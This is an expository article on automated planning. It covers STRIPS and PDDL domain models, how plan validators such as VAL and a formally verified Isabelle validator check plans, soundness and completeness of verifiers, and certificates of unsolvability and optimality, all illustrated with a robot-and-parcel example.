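# Plan Validators and Learned Verifiers in AI Planning: What Each Guarantees and What Happens When the Model Is Wrong

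## Plans, domain models and the task of checking a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before acting. A planner receives a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal. For most of the field's history the planner was a search program. It may now also be a large language model, which can write a plausible sequence without any assurance that the steps fit together. Either way, the plan has to be checked. Plan validators do this by simulating the plan against a written description of the actions. Learned verifiers are models that judge the plan based on their training.

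### States, actions and plans

The usual notation goes back to a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem-solving program, then still unfinished, for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. They gave each action a name, a precondition, a list of statements that the action makes true (the add list) and a list of statements that stop being true (the delete list). Everything on neither list stays as it was. An earlier system had needed explicit rules stating, for example, that a box stays put when the robot drives somewhere else, and the STRIPS convention made these unnecessary. However, if the person writing the description forgets an effect, then under that description the effect does not happen.

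Later work mostly uses a simplified version. An *atom* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the door is open". A *state* is the set of atoms true at one moment, and any atom outside the set counts as false. The *initial state* is the state at the start, and the *goal* is a set of atoms that must be true at the end. An *action* $a$ has *preconditions* $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which must be true for the action to be possible, *add effects* $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and *delete effects* $\mathrm{del}(a)$. If the preconditions hold in state $S$, the next state is

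$$S' = (S \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. The *domain model* is a written description of what each action requires and what it changes.

Take a robot in room A that must bring a parcel to room B through a closed door. Four actions are enough.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up (in room x) | robot in x, parcel in x, hand free | holding parcel | parcel in x, hand free |
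| Open door | door closed | door open | door closed |
| Move (from x to y) | robot in x, door open | robot in y | robot in x |
| Drop (in room x) | robot in x, holding parcel | parcel in x, hand free | holding parcel |

The initial state is {robot in A, parcel in A, hand free, door closed} and the goal is {parcel in B}. In this model, opening the door does not require a free hand.

The plan *pick up, open door, move to B, drop* succeeds. All three preconditions of picking up hold at the start, and afterwards the state is {robot in A, holding parcel, door closed}. Opening the door requires only that the door be closed, and it changes the state to {robot in A, holding parcel, door open}. Moving to B gives {robot in B, holding parcel, door open}, and dropping the parcel gives {robot in B, parcel in B, hand free, door open}, which contains the goal.

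A plan can fail because a step is impossible or because the goal is not met at the end. In *pick up, move to B, open door, drop*, the robot cannot move to B because the door is still closed. In *pick up, open door, move to B*, every step is possible, but the robot ends up in B still holding the parcel, so the goal "parcel in B" is false.

Definitions differ on what an impossible step does to a plan. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) defines an action whose preconditions fail as leaving the state unchanged. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) requires every action's preconditions to hold when its turn comes. Suppose a "move to B" whose preconditions fail is added to the start of the successful plan. Under Bylander's definition, that step does nothing, the other four deliver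 the parcel, and the sequence is a solution. Under the stricter definition, the sequence is invalid. The choice of definition doesn't affect whether some plan exists, because the idle steps can be removed, but it can determine whether a particular plan is valid. For plan checking, a *valid plan* is therefore a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal, according to a given domain model.

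### PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is the standard language for writing such descriptions so that programs can read them. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition in which different planners had to attempt the same problems. They meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice about which actions to use for which goals.

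A PDDL description has two parts. The domain part lists the predicates (the templates from which atoms come) and the actions. The problem part lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Two of the parcel actions look like this:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (door-closed)
  :effect (and (door-open) (not (door-closed))))

(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?x) (door-open))
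  :effect (and (robot-in ?y) (not (robot-in ?x))))
```

The problem part then contains:

```
(:init (robot-in A) (parcel-in A) (hand-free) (door-closed))
(:goal (parcel-in B))
```

In PDDL, a delete effect is an effect with "not" in front of it, so there is no separate delete list. The names with question marks are parameters, so one written action covers a move from A to B and a move back. It also covers a "move" from A to A, which both adds and deletes "robot in A". Abdulaziz and Lammich apply deletes before adds, so the robot stays in A, whereas the opposite order would leave it with no location.

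The names have no meaning to the program. The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that a predicate's meaning depends entirely on which actions change it and which instances of it are true at the start. Nothing in the file above rules out a door that is open and closed at once. The two atoms exclude each other only because the one action that adds "door open" also deletes "door closed". If the author had left out that deletion, a program would accept a door that is both open and closed without reporting an error.

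Full PDDL allows much more than STRIPS, including "or" and "for all" in preconditions, effects that occur only under a condition, and numerical quantities such as cost. Most planners support only part of the language.

### Finding a plan and checking one

The parcel task has eight atoms, which give $2^8 = 256$ conceivable states, but the robot can reach only eight of them. A person can see the solution at a glance. But each additional atom doubles the number of conceivable states, and the shortest plan for a task with $n$ atoms can be exponentially long in $n$, though it always has fewer than $2^n$ steps.

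Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The hardness proof encodes a computer as a planning problem. Atoms record the symbol at each position of a memory tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's state, and actions carry out the machine's transitions. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, so a fast planning method would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

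Bylander found that actions with only two preconditions and two effects are enough for this. Picking up the parcel has three of each. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on his finding and studies planning with one precondition and one effect per action, whose exact difficulty is still open. These are worst-case results, and particular domains can be easy.

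Checking a plan is easier than finding one. Helmert and Röger (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *Computational Complexity of Planning*, give a short procedure that solves the planning problem if it is allowed to guess. It starts in the initial state and accepts if the goal holds. Otherwise it guesses an action, fails if the action's preconditions do not hold, applies its effects and repeats. The guessing is the only hard part. Replacing each guess with the next action of a supplied plan, and testing the goal once at the end, turns the procedure into a plan checker. The checker goes through the plan once, and its work grows with the number of actions times the size of each. The four-step parcel plan requires eight look-ups of preconditions and one of the goal.

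Checking a plan can take exponentially long, because the plan itself can be exponentially long. This differs from NP problems such as graph colouring, where a solution is always short enough to check quickly. For a plan of ordinary length, though, checking is far easier than finding the plan, which makes it attractive to separate the two tasks. Any method can then propose the plan, even one that nobody understands or trusts, as long as a reliable check follows. Abdulaziz and Lammich point out that plans can be too long, and the underlying state spaces too large, for checking by hand to be realistic.

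The complexity result proves that an efficient procedure for checking plans exists, but it doesn't show that a given trained language model carries out that procedure. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that the result doesn't imply that a language model is better at checking plans than at writing them. The result applies to procedures that actually solve the problem, and there is no particular reason to expect a system that makes approximate guesses at both tasks to do better at one of them. The paper's view of language models as approximate retrieval is contestable, but this argument doesn't depend on all of it.

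### Soundness, completeness and the two errors

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it judges an incorrect plan correct, and a *false rejection* when it judges a correct plan incorrect. Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". For example, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) counts a false positive when a language model deems an invalid plan valid.

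A verifier is *sound* if it never commits a false acceptance and *complete* if it never commits a false rejection. Write $C(x)$ for the set of correct plans for a problem $x$. Then for every problem $x$ and plan $p$:

- Soundness: if the verifier accepts $p$, then $p \in C(x)$.
- Completeness: if $p \in C(x)$, then the verifier accepts $p$.

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Useful verifiers often have one property and fall somewhat short of the other. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) illustrates this with computer programs. A test suite is unsound because a faulty program may pass every test. Formal verification tools such as Dafny are sound with respect to the specification but incomplete, because they fail to verify some correct programs.

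Which error is worse depends on what happens next. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a plan verifier whose inference rules derive only true facts but may miss some, and treats the resulting rejections as only a loss of efficiency. That is fair as long as the system can gather more facts or try another plan. If the rejected plan was the only one, the system fails to move the parcel out of room A.

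Requiring soundness can also lead to many more mistakes when a program has to learn what to accept. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers learning from a finite class of $N$ candidate verifiers. If both false acceptances and false rejections are allowed, a majority vote keeps the total number of mistakes to the order of $\log N$. If false acceptances are forbidden, then for some classes every method can be forced to make at least $N-1$ mistakes, all of them false rejections. Checking a STRIPS plan against a given domain model doesn't require this trade-off, because the definition of a valid plan is itself a finite procedure. A program that carries it out correctly is both sound and complete relative to that model.

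This may be why papers on language models so often write "sound verifier" when they rely on both soundness and completeness. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) states that with a sound verifier in the loop "every correct answer will be accepted properly". That requires completeness, because a verifier that is only sound could reject every correct answer.

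A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect plans that it accepts, which can be very different from the share of accepted plans that are incorrect. Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, of which 10 are correct, and a verifier accepts all 10 correct plans and 9 of the 90 incorrect ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10%, but 9 of the 19 plans it accepted, nearly half, are incorrect.

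### Correct relative to what?

A plan validator computes its verdict from a domain model. VAL, the validator that Stechly and colleagues used, reads the PDDL files and the plan and follows the actions in order. A learned verifier estimates whether the plan is correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) writes such a verifier as a function $v(x,z)$ with values between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that $z$ is a correct solution to problem $x$. The verifier may be a reward model trained to score answers or a general language model asked for its judgement. It can assess a plan when no domain model exists, which is a large practical advantage. But it can err in both directions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones.

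Even a plan validator's guarantee depends on the domain model it uses. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024), which argues that language models should propose plans and external programs should check them, describes a plan that has passed the validator VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model".

Suppose the real robot has one hand and needs it to open the door. The plan *pick up, open door, move to B, drop* fails because the robot is already holding the parcel when it reaches for the handle, while *open door, pick up, move to B, drop* works. Both plans are valid in the domain model because "open door" has no precondition requiring a free hand. A validator that accepts the first plan is therefore correct relative to the model, but it has made a false acceptance relative to the real building. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes asked their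 readers to distinguish the operator, which changes a description, from the routine that moves the robot.

So a claim that a verifier is sound or accurate is incomplete until it specifies the standard of correctness. Learned verifiers also need a standard, because somebody has to decide which of their verdicts count as errors. Valmeekam and colleagues scored GPT-4's verdicts on plans against VAL's. Under that scoring, if a language model rejected the first parcel plan on the grounds that a robot with its hand full cannot work a door handle, its verdict would count as a false rejection.

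## What a validator's acceptance proves

What a plan validator's acceptance proves depends on what the program computes. Abdulaziz and Lammich give the clearest account for plans that are simple sequences of actions. They wrote a validator and a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

### The validation algorithm

The program reads a domain, a problem and a plan. Each step of the plan is an action name with arguments, such as "move, A, B". The procedure in Abdulaziz and Lammich runs roughly as follows.

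1. Check that the problem is well formed. Action names must be unique, and the files must declare every predicate they use and apply it to arguments of the right type.
2. Make the initial state the current state.
3. Take the next step of the plan, find the action with that name, check that the arguments fit its parameters, and substitute them.
4. Test the action's preconditions in the current state, counting every atom outside the state as false. If they don't hold, stop with an error.
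5. Remove the delete effects from the state, then insert the add effects. Go back to step 3 if any actions remain.
6. Test the goal in the final state.

The well-formedness check catches a misspelt predicate, because nobody declared it. It can't catch a precondition that the author forgot to write.

For the parcel plan *pick up, open door, move to B, drop*, the simulation goes like this:

| Action | Preconditions tested | Removed | Added | State afterwards |
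|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up in A | robot in A, parcel in A, hand free | parcel in A, hand free | holding parcel | robot in A, holding parcel, door closed |
| Open door | door closed | door closed | door open | robot in A, holding parcel, door open |
| Move from A to B | robot in A, door open | robot in A | robot in B | robot in B, holding parcel, door open |
| Drop in B | robot in B, holding parcel | holding parcel | parcel in B, hand free | robot in B, parcel in B, hand free, door open |

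Every test succeeds and the last state contains "parcel in B", so the program accepts.

Swapping the two middle steps leaves the door closed when the robot tries to move. The verified validator stops at that step with the message "Precondition not satisfied".

VAL reports only that the plan failed when run without options, but its verbose mode also names the failing action and gives repair advice (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). VAL computes this advice from the structure of the precondition. For a single false atom, the advice is to make that atom true. For an "and", VAL lists every part that fails, and for an "or", it lists the alternatives, any one of which would be enough. In the parcel case, the only advice is to make "door open" true before the move. For the plan that stops after *move to B*, the advice is to make the goal "parcel in B" true.

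This advice identifies the missing condition but generally not the action that should supply it. Howey and colleagues note that finding a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning. The parcel plan is easy to repair because only one action opens the door, and the plan already contains it, one step too late.

### The definition and the theorem

Abdulaziz and Lammich define validity recursively. Write $\mathrm{path}(S, \pi, S')$ for "the action sequence $\pi$ leads from state $S$ to state $S'$", $\langle\rangle$ for the empty sequence and $a \cdot \pi$ for the sequence that starts with action $a$ and continues with $\pi$. Then

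$$\mathrm{path}(S, \langle\rangle, S') \iff S = S'$$

$$\mathrm{path}(S, a \cdot \pi, S') \iff \mathrm{pre}(a) \text{ holds in } S \text{ and } \mathrm{path}\big((S \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),\ \pi,\ S'\big).$$

With initial state $I$ and goal $G$, a plan whose actions all have suitable arguments is valid when it leads from $I$ to a state that satisfies $G$:

$$\mathrm{valid}(\pi) \iff \text{there is an } S' \text{ such that } \mathrm{path}(I, \pi, S') \text{ and } G \text{ holds in } S'.$$

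The empty plan leads from a state only to itself, so it is valid exactly when the goal already holds at the start. For a longer plan, the second line checks the first action, then applies the same definition to the rest of the plan from the next state. In the plan with the swapped steps, the second line fails at "move", so the plan leads to no $S'$.

This looks so much like the algorithm that a proof connecting them may seem superfluous. But the definition uses mathematical sets and asks whether some state exists, whereas the program has to manage data structures, type checks and error messages. The correctness theorem ties the two together. For every problem $P$ and every action sequence $\pi$,

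$$\mathrm{check\_plan}(P, \pi) \text{ accepts} \iff P \text{ is well formed and } \pi \text{ is valid for } P.$$

The left-to-right direction of this theorem is soundness, and the right-to-left direction is completeness for well-formed problems. The theorem holds for all problems and plans in the supported part of PDDL, including those nobody has tried.

A validator can still reject a correct plan because the problem file has an error. In tests on competition problems, the verified validator rejected one problem from a woodworking domain because a list of objects was empty. VAL accepted such lists, but the published PDDL grammar requires at least one object.

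The supported part of PDDL includes types, equality, negation and "or" in preconditions, and action costs. Abdulaziz and Lammich say this covers the vast majority of the benchmarks of the International Planning Competition. It leaves out actions that take time, for which simulation is harder. Suppose a condition must hold throughout an action and depends on a quantity that changes continuously, such as a battery's charge. Howey and colleagues give the example

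$$t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0 \quad \text{for } t \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 3.$$

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is $-1$ at $t = 1$. Testing only the two ends would therefore lead to a false acceptance, so the validator has to find where the function crosses zero. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, refused to sacrifice accuracy for speed. At the time, they could guarantee validation only if all continuous change was linear, or if it was polynomial and no such condition involved a polynomial of degree above two.

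### Running cost

Checking the four-step parcel plan takes nine look-ups, five deletions and five insertions. The verified validator keeps its sets in balanced search trees, so each of these operations gets only slightly slower as the state grows.

Abdulaziz and Lammich measured run times on competition problems from 27 domains. In 25 of them, their validator's slowest run took less than 0.35 seconds. Its slowest run in any domain took about 5 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for VAL and 51 seconds for INVAL, a validator written to stay close to the definition of PDDL. Even 51 seconds would rarely matter for a single plan, but run times add up if a system checks millions of candidates.

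### From "accepted" to "will work"

A validator's acceptance proves a claim about the files it checked, not about the building where the parcel must be moved. Inferring from that acceptance that the plan will work requires five premises.

1. The program implements the definition of a valid plan.
2. The domain model describes the world. Each action in the plan is possible whenever its written preconditions hold, and it changes exactly what its written effects list.
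3. The world starts in the stated initial state.
4. The goal says what the person wanted.
5. Execution follows the plan, with the same actions in the same order and no interference from outside.

If all five premises are true, we can prove the conclusion one action at a time. The real starting state matches the file, by premise 3. Suppose the real state matches the simulated one before some action. The validator found that the action's preconditions hold, so the robot can perform it, and the result matches the next simulated state, by premises 2 and 5. The two states therefore still match at the end of the plan, where the goal holds, and the goal is what the person wanted, by premise 4.

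The theorem covers most of premise 1 and none of the others. It applies to the function that checks the plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich say that the proof does not cover the parser that reads the files or the command-line program that prints the result. Both of these, along with Isabelle, the software that checked the proof, belong to the *trusted base*, the parts of a checking system that people assume to be correct without proof. VAL has no such theorem, and Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it accepts some invalid plans.

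The definition of validity is also open to question, because proving a program correct requires first deciding what PDDL means. Howey and colleagues had made this point about planners fourteen years earlier, noting that a proof that a planner is sound holds relative to its authors' formulation of the semantics. Two planners could each have such a proof even if a plan is valid under one formulation and invalid under the other.

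The validator checks only the files, so it can't tell whether premises 2 to 5, which are about the building, the robot and the person's wishes, are true. Premise 2 is false for the one-handed robot that can't open the door while holding the parcel. It is also false if the gripper sometimes slips, because each action in the model has a single outcome. Premise 3 is false if the robot is already holding a mug when the plan begins. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. It is false if the person also wanted the door closed, because the goal {parcel in B} doesn't include that and the accepted plan leaves the door open. Premise 5 is false if a draught blows the door shut after the robot has opened it.

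The argument's premises are sufficient but not necessary for a plan to work, so an accepted plan may work even if one of them is false. For example, an error in the model about an action the plan never uses does not affect the plan.

### When no plan exists

A validator judges one plan at a time, so even a thousand rejections don't show that a task has no valid plan. A planner may report that a task is unsolvable, but for a long time nobody could check such a report independently. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) mentions that the first competition for proving tasks unsolvable had to discourage guessing by disqualifying a planner from any domain in which it wrongly reported a task as unsolvable.

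Their remedy is for the planner to output a certificate along with its answer. The certificate describes a set $S$ of states with these properties:

- the initial state is in $S$;
- no goal state is in $S$;
- every action that is possible in a state in $S$ leads to a state in $S$.

A set of states $S$ certifies that a task is unsolvable if it contains the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of it. The robot starts inside $S$ and can't leave, so it never reaches a goal. Conversely, if a task is unsolvable, the set of all reachable states has these properties, so every unsolvable task has a certificate.

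The parcel task becomes unsolvable if we add "door closed" to the goal, because the robot has to open the door and no action in the model closes it. For a certificate, let $S$ be the set of states in which "door closed" is not true together with any of "door open", "robot in B" or "parcel in B". $S$ contains the initial state but no goal state, since every goal state contains both "door closed" and "parcel in B".

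Finally, no action leads out of $S$. No action adds "door closed", so an action could only break the rule by adding one of the other three atoms while the door stays closed. Opening the door adds "door open" but removes "door closed". Moving to B requires "door open", and dropping the parcel in B requires "robot in B". $S$ rules out both atoms while the door is closed. So no plan exists.

This set contains 144 of the 256 conceivable states, although the robot can reach only eight. The larger set is easier to describe, and checking it meant examining each action without listing any states. Eriksson and colleagues prove that a program can check a certificate in time polynomial in the certificate's size when the set is written in one of several restricted logical forms. The parcel certificate is written in one of these forms, in which each condition mentions at most two atoms.

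A certificate of unsolvability may be very large. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which few complexity theorists believe. Time limits also matter in practice. Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks, allowing 30 minutes for planning and four hours for checking. In one configuration, the ordinary planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable, the certifying version produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checker confirmed 123. In another, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. The checker ran out of time or memory on the remaining certificates and found none of them wrong.

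A year later, *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaced the single set with a proof in steps. The proof marks sets of states as "dead", meaning that no plan passes through them, and ends by showing that the initial state or every goal state is dead. A planner that uses several methods to rule out states can combine their results, even when each needs a different logical form. With the new proofs, the checker confirmed 167 and 184 tasks in the two configurations, compared with 125 and 163 for the old certificates in the same experiment. In one extreme case, the proof was 60 kilobytes and the old certificate was 19 gigabytes.

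These experiments also revealed an unexpected mismatch between one planner's code and its published description. The planner's proofs failed the check in two domains because they followed the description, while the code used a stronger method for ruling out states. Once the proofs included the missing information, they passed.

### When a cheaper plan might exist

Acceptance doesn't show that a plan is good either. *Pick up, drop, pick up, open door, move to B, drop* is valid, but its first two steps are unnecessary. To show that a plan is *optimal*, meaning that no valid plan costs less, one has to validate it and prove a lower bound on the cost of every valid plan. The validated plan is optimal if its cost equals that bound.

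In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tried two ways of certifying the bound. One is to certify that a modified task is unsolvable. For a plan that costs 4, this method adds a budget to the task that allows only plans costing at most 3, then certifies that the new task has no solution. This works for any task in principle, but it can require an extremely large amount of computation. In their example, a robot must turn on $n$ lights with $n$ switches. A planner with a good estimate of the remaining cost finds the optimal plan after examining $n$ states. To prove that $n-1$ actions are too few, the same planner must examine $2^n - 1 - n$ states, because its estimate doesn't account for the budget. Nothing checks the program that adds the budget, either.

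The other method proves the bound directly, by establishing a minimum cost of reaching the goal from larger and larger sets of states. When the search used no estimate of the remaining cost, the certifying planner produced certificates for 620 of the 700 tasks that the ordinary planner solved, and the checker confirmed 607 of them. Producing the certificates made planning about ten times slower on average.

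Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the idea of a set that the robot can't leave to pairs of a state and the cost of getting there. In the parcel task, suppose each action costs 1. The eight reachable states and the lowest cost of reaching each are:

| State | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| robot in A, parcel in A, hand free, door closed | 0 |
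| robot in A, holding parcel, door closed | 1 |
| robot in A, parcel in A, hand free, door open | 1 |
| robot in A, holding parcel, door open | 2 |
| robot in B, parcel in A, hand free, door open | 2 |
| robot in B, holding parcel, door open | 3 |
| robot in B, parcel in B, hand free, door open | 4 |
| robot in A, parcel in B, hand free, door open | 5 |

The robot is always in one of the states in the table and has always spent at least the cost listed for that state. This is true at the start, and it stays true because each possible action costs 1 and leads to a state in the table whose listed cost is at most 1 higher. The two states with the parcel in B have listed costs of 4 and 5, so every plan costs at least 4 and the four-step plan is optimal.

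A realistic task has far too many states for a table, so Dold and colleagues write the claim as linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Each atom has one variable, and others encode the cost in binary. The planner supplies proofs that the claim holds at the start, that every action preserves it and that it rules out reaching the goal for less than the bound. VeriPB, an existing checker for this kind of proof, can verify them without information about how the planner searched. Dold and colleagues show that writing the proof slows A\*, the standard search method in optimal planning, by at most a constant factor, provided that proving its cost estimates also slows their calculation by at most a constant factor.

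*Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in an online archive of Isabelle proofs, formalises this work, including the theorem that a certificate rules out any plan with a cost below the certified bound. Language models wrote most of the entry, with some human guidance. Isabelle checks every proof step, so the proofs depend little on the models' reliability, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorems match those in the paper.

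Certificates of unsolvability and optimality depend more on premise 2 than the acceptance of a plan does. Accepting a plan requires the model to be right only about the actions in the plan. We can conclude that no plan, or no better plan, exists in the real building only if the model includes every action that could help and gives no action stricter preconditions than it has in reality. For example, the task with "door closed" in its goal has a correct certificate of unsolvability, but a robot that can push a door shut could still complete the task.

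## Whether the validator program can be trusted

The first premise is that the program implements the definition of a valid plan. Nobody has proved that VAL does, although the organisers of most planning competitions have relied on it.

### VAL and INVAL

Drew McDermott, who proposed PDDL with the committee of the first planning competition, also wrote a simple validator for plans that are plain sequences of actions. The third competition added actions that take time. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that entrants in that competition generated over 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. Derek Long and colleagues wrote VAL to check them, and the entrants also used it while developing their planners.

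*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) explains why a program had to accompany the formal definition of what PDDL files mean. Few people read such a definition in detail and even fewer understand all of it, but anyone can run a plan through a validator and see the result. If people learn the rules from the program, however, they may learn its mistakes as rules, and planners adjusted until VAL accepted their output won't expose those mistakes.

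Patrik Haslum wrote a second validator, *INVAL*, for this reason. He kept it simple and close to the published definitions, giving up speed and support for temporal plans. A user can be more confident in a verdict when the two programs agree, but agreement is not conclusive, since both accept the empty object lists that the published grammar forbids. If they disagree, one of them has a flaw or the language definition is ambiguous.

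### The faults

Abdulaziz and Lammich ran VAL, INVAL and their own verified validator on plans for competition problems. Their per-domain results add up to 1,374 plans accepted by INVAL, 1,373 by the verified validator and 1,263 by VAL. VAL crashed on 111 instances, which accounts for the whole gap between it and INVAL. A script that counts every output other than "valid" as a failure would have recorded those 111 correct plans as wrong.

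The more serious fault appeared only outside the competition problems. VAL sometimes confused two different atoms when it tested a precondition. If an action required (P OA OB), VAL treated that precondition as met when the state contained (P O AOB). For example, if P means that a door connects two rooms, VAL could let a robot move from room OA to room OB because a door connects room O to room AOB. Abdulaziz and Lammich built examples in which VAL accepted an incorrect plan because of this fault.

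The cause isn't given, but both atoms read "POAOB" without the spaces, which suggests that VAL joined the names together before comparing them. If so, names like room1 and room2 would never trigger the fault, and it probably affected few published results.

VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, so it was neither sound nor complete. With its type checker on, INVAL ran forever on domains with cyclic types, such as one that declares a truck to be a kind of vehicle and a vehicle to be a kind of truck. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all of these bugs in 2018. They argue that the competition problems on which developers naturally test validators had not revealed them, and that this is a reason to prove validators correct.

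### Proving the program correct

A programmer who writes a validator directly in C++, as VAL's authors did, mixes the definition of a valid plan with everything that makes the program fast. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote the definition separately, in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. They counted the lines that each system needs for the same concepts:

| Concept | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
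| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Action possible in a state | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Well-formed action | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

The comparison is only indicative, because the programs support different features. Still, a person can read 50 lines carefully.

The Isabelle version is short partly because its definitions don't have to be executable. For example, it defines one type as falling under another if a chain of "is a kind of" declarations links them, without specifying how to find the chain. To get a program, Abdulaziz and Lammich refined the definition in steps. They first replaced such statements with algorithms, in this case a depth-first search, and proved that each algorithm gives the same answer as the statement it replaces. They then replaced mathematical sets with search trees, and Isabelle generated Standard ML code from the result. Optimisations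 are safe because each one needs its own proof. One of them combines checking an action's preconditions with applying its effects, so that the program fills in the action's arguments only once.

Verified programs are often slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich cite a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than Spin, an unverified one. Their own validator did much better after several rounds of tuning. Its slowest run on logistics plans took 0.024 seconds, half as long as VAL's. The five-second run mentioned earlier was in the nomystery domain. VAL's time there was much shorter, but it may exclude the hardest plans, because VAL accepted only 37 of the 50.

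A validator that faithfully implements a wrong definition is still wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several "sanity checking" theorems that a correct definition should imply. One theorem states that executing a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state, such as one with an undeclared predicate. Another shows that the definition agrees with an independent account of STRIPS by Lifschitz, in which an added atom is true after the action and a deleted one is false unless the action also adds it. This proof would have failed if somebody had swapped the add and delete lists. But people still have to read the theorems and judge whether they are the right ones.

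Users have to trust only one part of Isabelle itself, the kernel, which is the small core that must approve every proof step. A bug elsewhere in Isabelle's proof tools leads to a rejected proof, not a false theorem. Users also have to trust the definition, the code generator, the Standard ML compiler, the parser and the command-line program.

An error in the parser could undo the guarantee. Suppose the parser dropped the "not" in the effect of opening the door, so that "door closed" stayed true. The verified checker would then accept *pick up, open door, move to B, drop* for the task whose goal includes a closed door, although that task has no valid plan. The theorem would still be true, because it applies to the problem the parser passed on.

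One can also leave the checker unverified and produce a proof for each plan. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, do this with a small logic whose statements have the form "plan $f$ leads from state $P$ to state $Q$". It has a rule for applying one action, a rule for joining two plans, and a "frame" rule for preserving an atom that an action doesn't touch. They proved in the language Agda that any plan with a derivation leads from $P$ to $Q$. A script writes the derivation and Agda checks it, so a bug in the script's proof search can only cause a rejection. This does not protect against bugs in the translation of the PDDL files into Agda.

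Checking a plan in Agda is much slower than running a verified validator. Agda took between 10 and 42 seconds to check plans of 9 to 24 actions. The proof for the 24-action plan had 887 rule applications, of which 838 were frame steps. Hill and colleagues say their script generates needlessly long proofs. But Agda can also turn the checked plan into an executable program, and a developer can add further guarantees, such as a limit on the energy that a robot uses. A follow-up, *Actions You Can Handle* (2021), automates verification and execution from PDDL files.

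### Ambiguous types and actions that take time

All of this assumes that people agree on what PDDL means. They mostly do for simple sequences of actions, but the meaning of some features, such as the "either" type, is open to dispute, and no proof can settle which reading is right. Suppose a file declares an object as "either a truck or a car", and an action accepts "either a truck or a boat". Abdulaziz and Lammich require every possible type of the object to fall under one of the accepted types, so they reject this object because it might be a car. Someone else could reasonably accept it because it might be a truck. Abdulaziz and Lammich left out the use of "either" in declaring the type hierarchy because existing validators seem to interpret it differently.

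A valid plan is much harder to define when actions take time. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the Isabelle work to such actions. Each action has preconditions and effects at both its start and its end, and an invariant that must hold in between. Actions can overlap. States change only at the finitely many moments when an action starts or ends, so the validator needs to check each invariant only finitely many times.

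The difficulty is what happens when two changes occur at the same moment. Under the non-interference rule, simultaneous changes $a$ and $b$ are allowed only if

$$\mathrm{atoms}(\mathrm{pre}(a)) \cap (\mathrm{add}(b) \cup \mathrm{del}(b)) = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{add}(a) \cap \mathrm{del}(b) = \emptyset,$$

and the same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. So neither may change an atom that the other's precondition mentions, and neither may add what the other deletes.

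Suppose the robot's door finishes opening at time 5 and the robot starts moving at the same moment. The end of the opening adds "door open", which the start of the move requires, so the two interfere and the plan is invalid. Howey and Long compare atoms to shared computer memory, which many processes may read at once but none may read while another is writing. McDermott and others instead allowed simultaneous actions to happen in sequence, and under that rule the robot's plan could be valid. Howey and Long object that a real system couldn't guarantee the order of simultaneous events.

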